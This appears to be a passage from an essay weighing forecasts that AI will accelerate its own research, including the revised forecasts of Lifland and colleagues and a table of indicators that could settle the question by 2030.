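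Lifland and colleagues, who expect automated AI researchers in 2027, are the most confident that change is close. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest model gave under a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, but they now read METR's report on Anthropic as showing that speedup. A surprise this large is a good reason to revise a model, but it also shows how badly the model described the causes. People who say that AI has made centuries of data obsolete are now relying on some of the shortest trends, since the simplest new forecasts from Lifland and colleagues extend trends only a year or so long.

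The two sides make different predictions that people could check by 2030.

| What to watch | If AI is removing the old limit on research | If the old limits still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Keeps falling quickly after OpenAI's backlog runs out | Returns to something like its earlier pace |
| Progress at AI companies | Speeds up again without a new method of training | Stays at its new rate or slows |
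| Judgement | Models choose good research projects and meet Epoch's standard | People still have to choose the projects |
| Time between generations of AI | Shrinks well below three months | Stays at several months |
| US output per hour | Grows by more than 4 percent a year | Grows by 1 to 3 percent a year |

The first four should give an answer sooner than the last. Another jump like the one in the 1930s would not push growth above 4 percent, but growth that fast might not show up by 2030 even if AI were doing most research by then. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect roughly that combination of faster research and ordinary economic growth. Patel and Erdil's disagreement about AI's abilities could therefore be settled well before anyone knows how those abilities affect economic growth.
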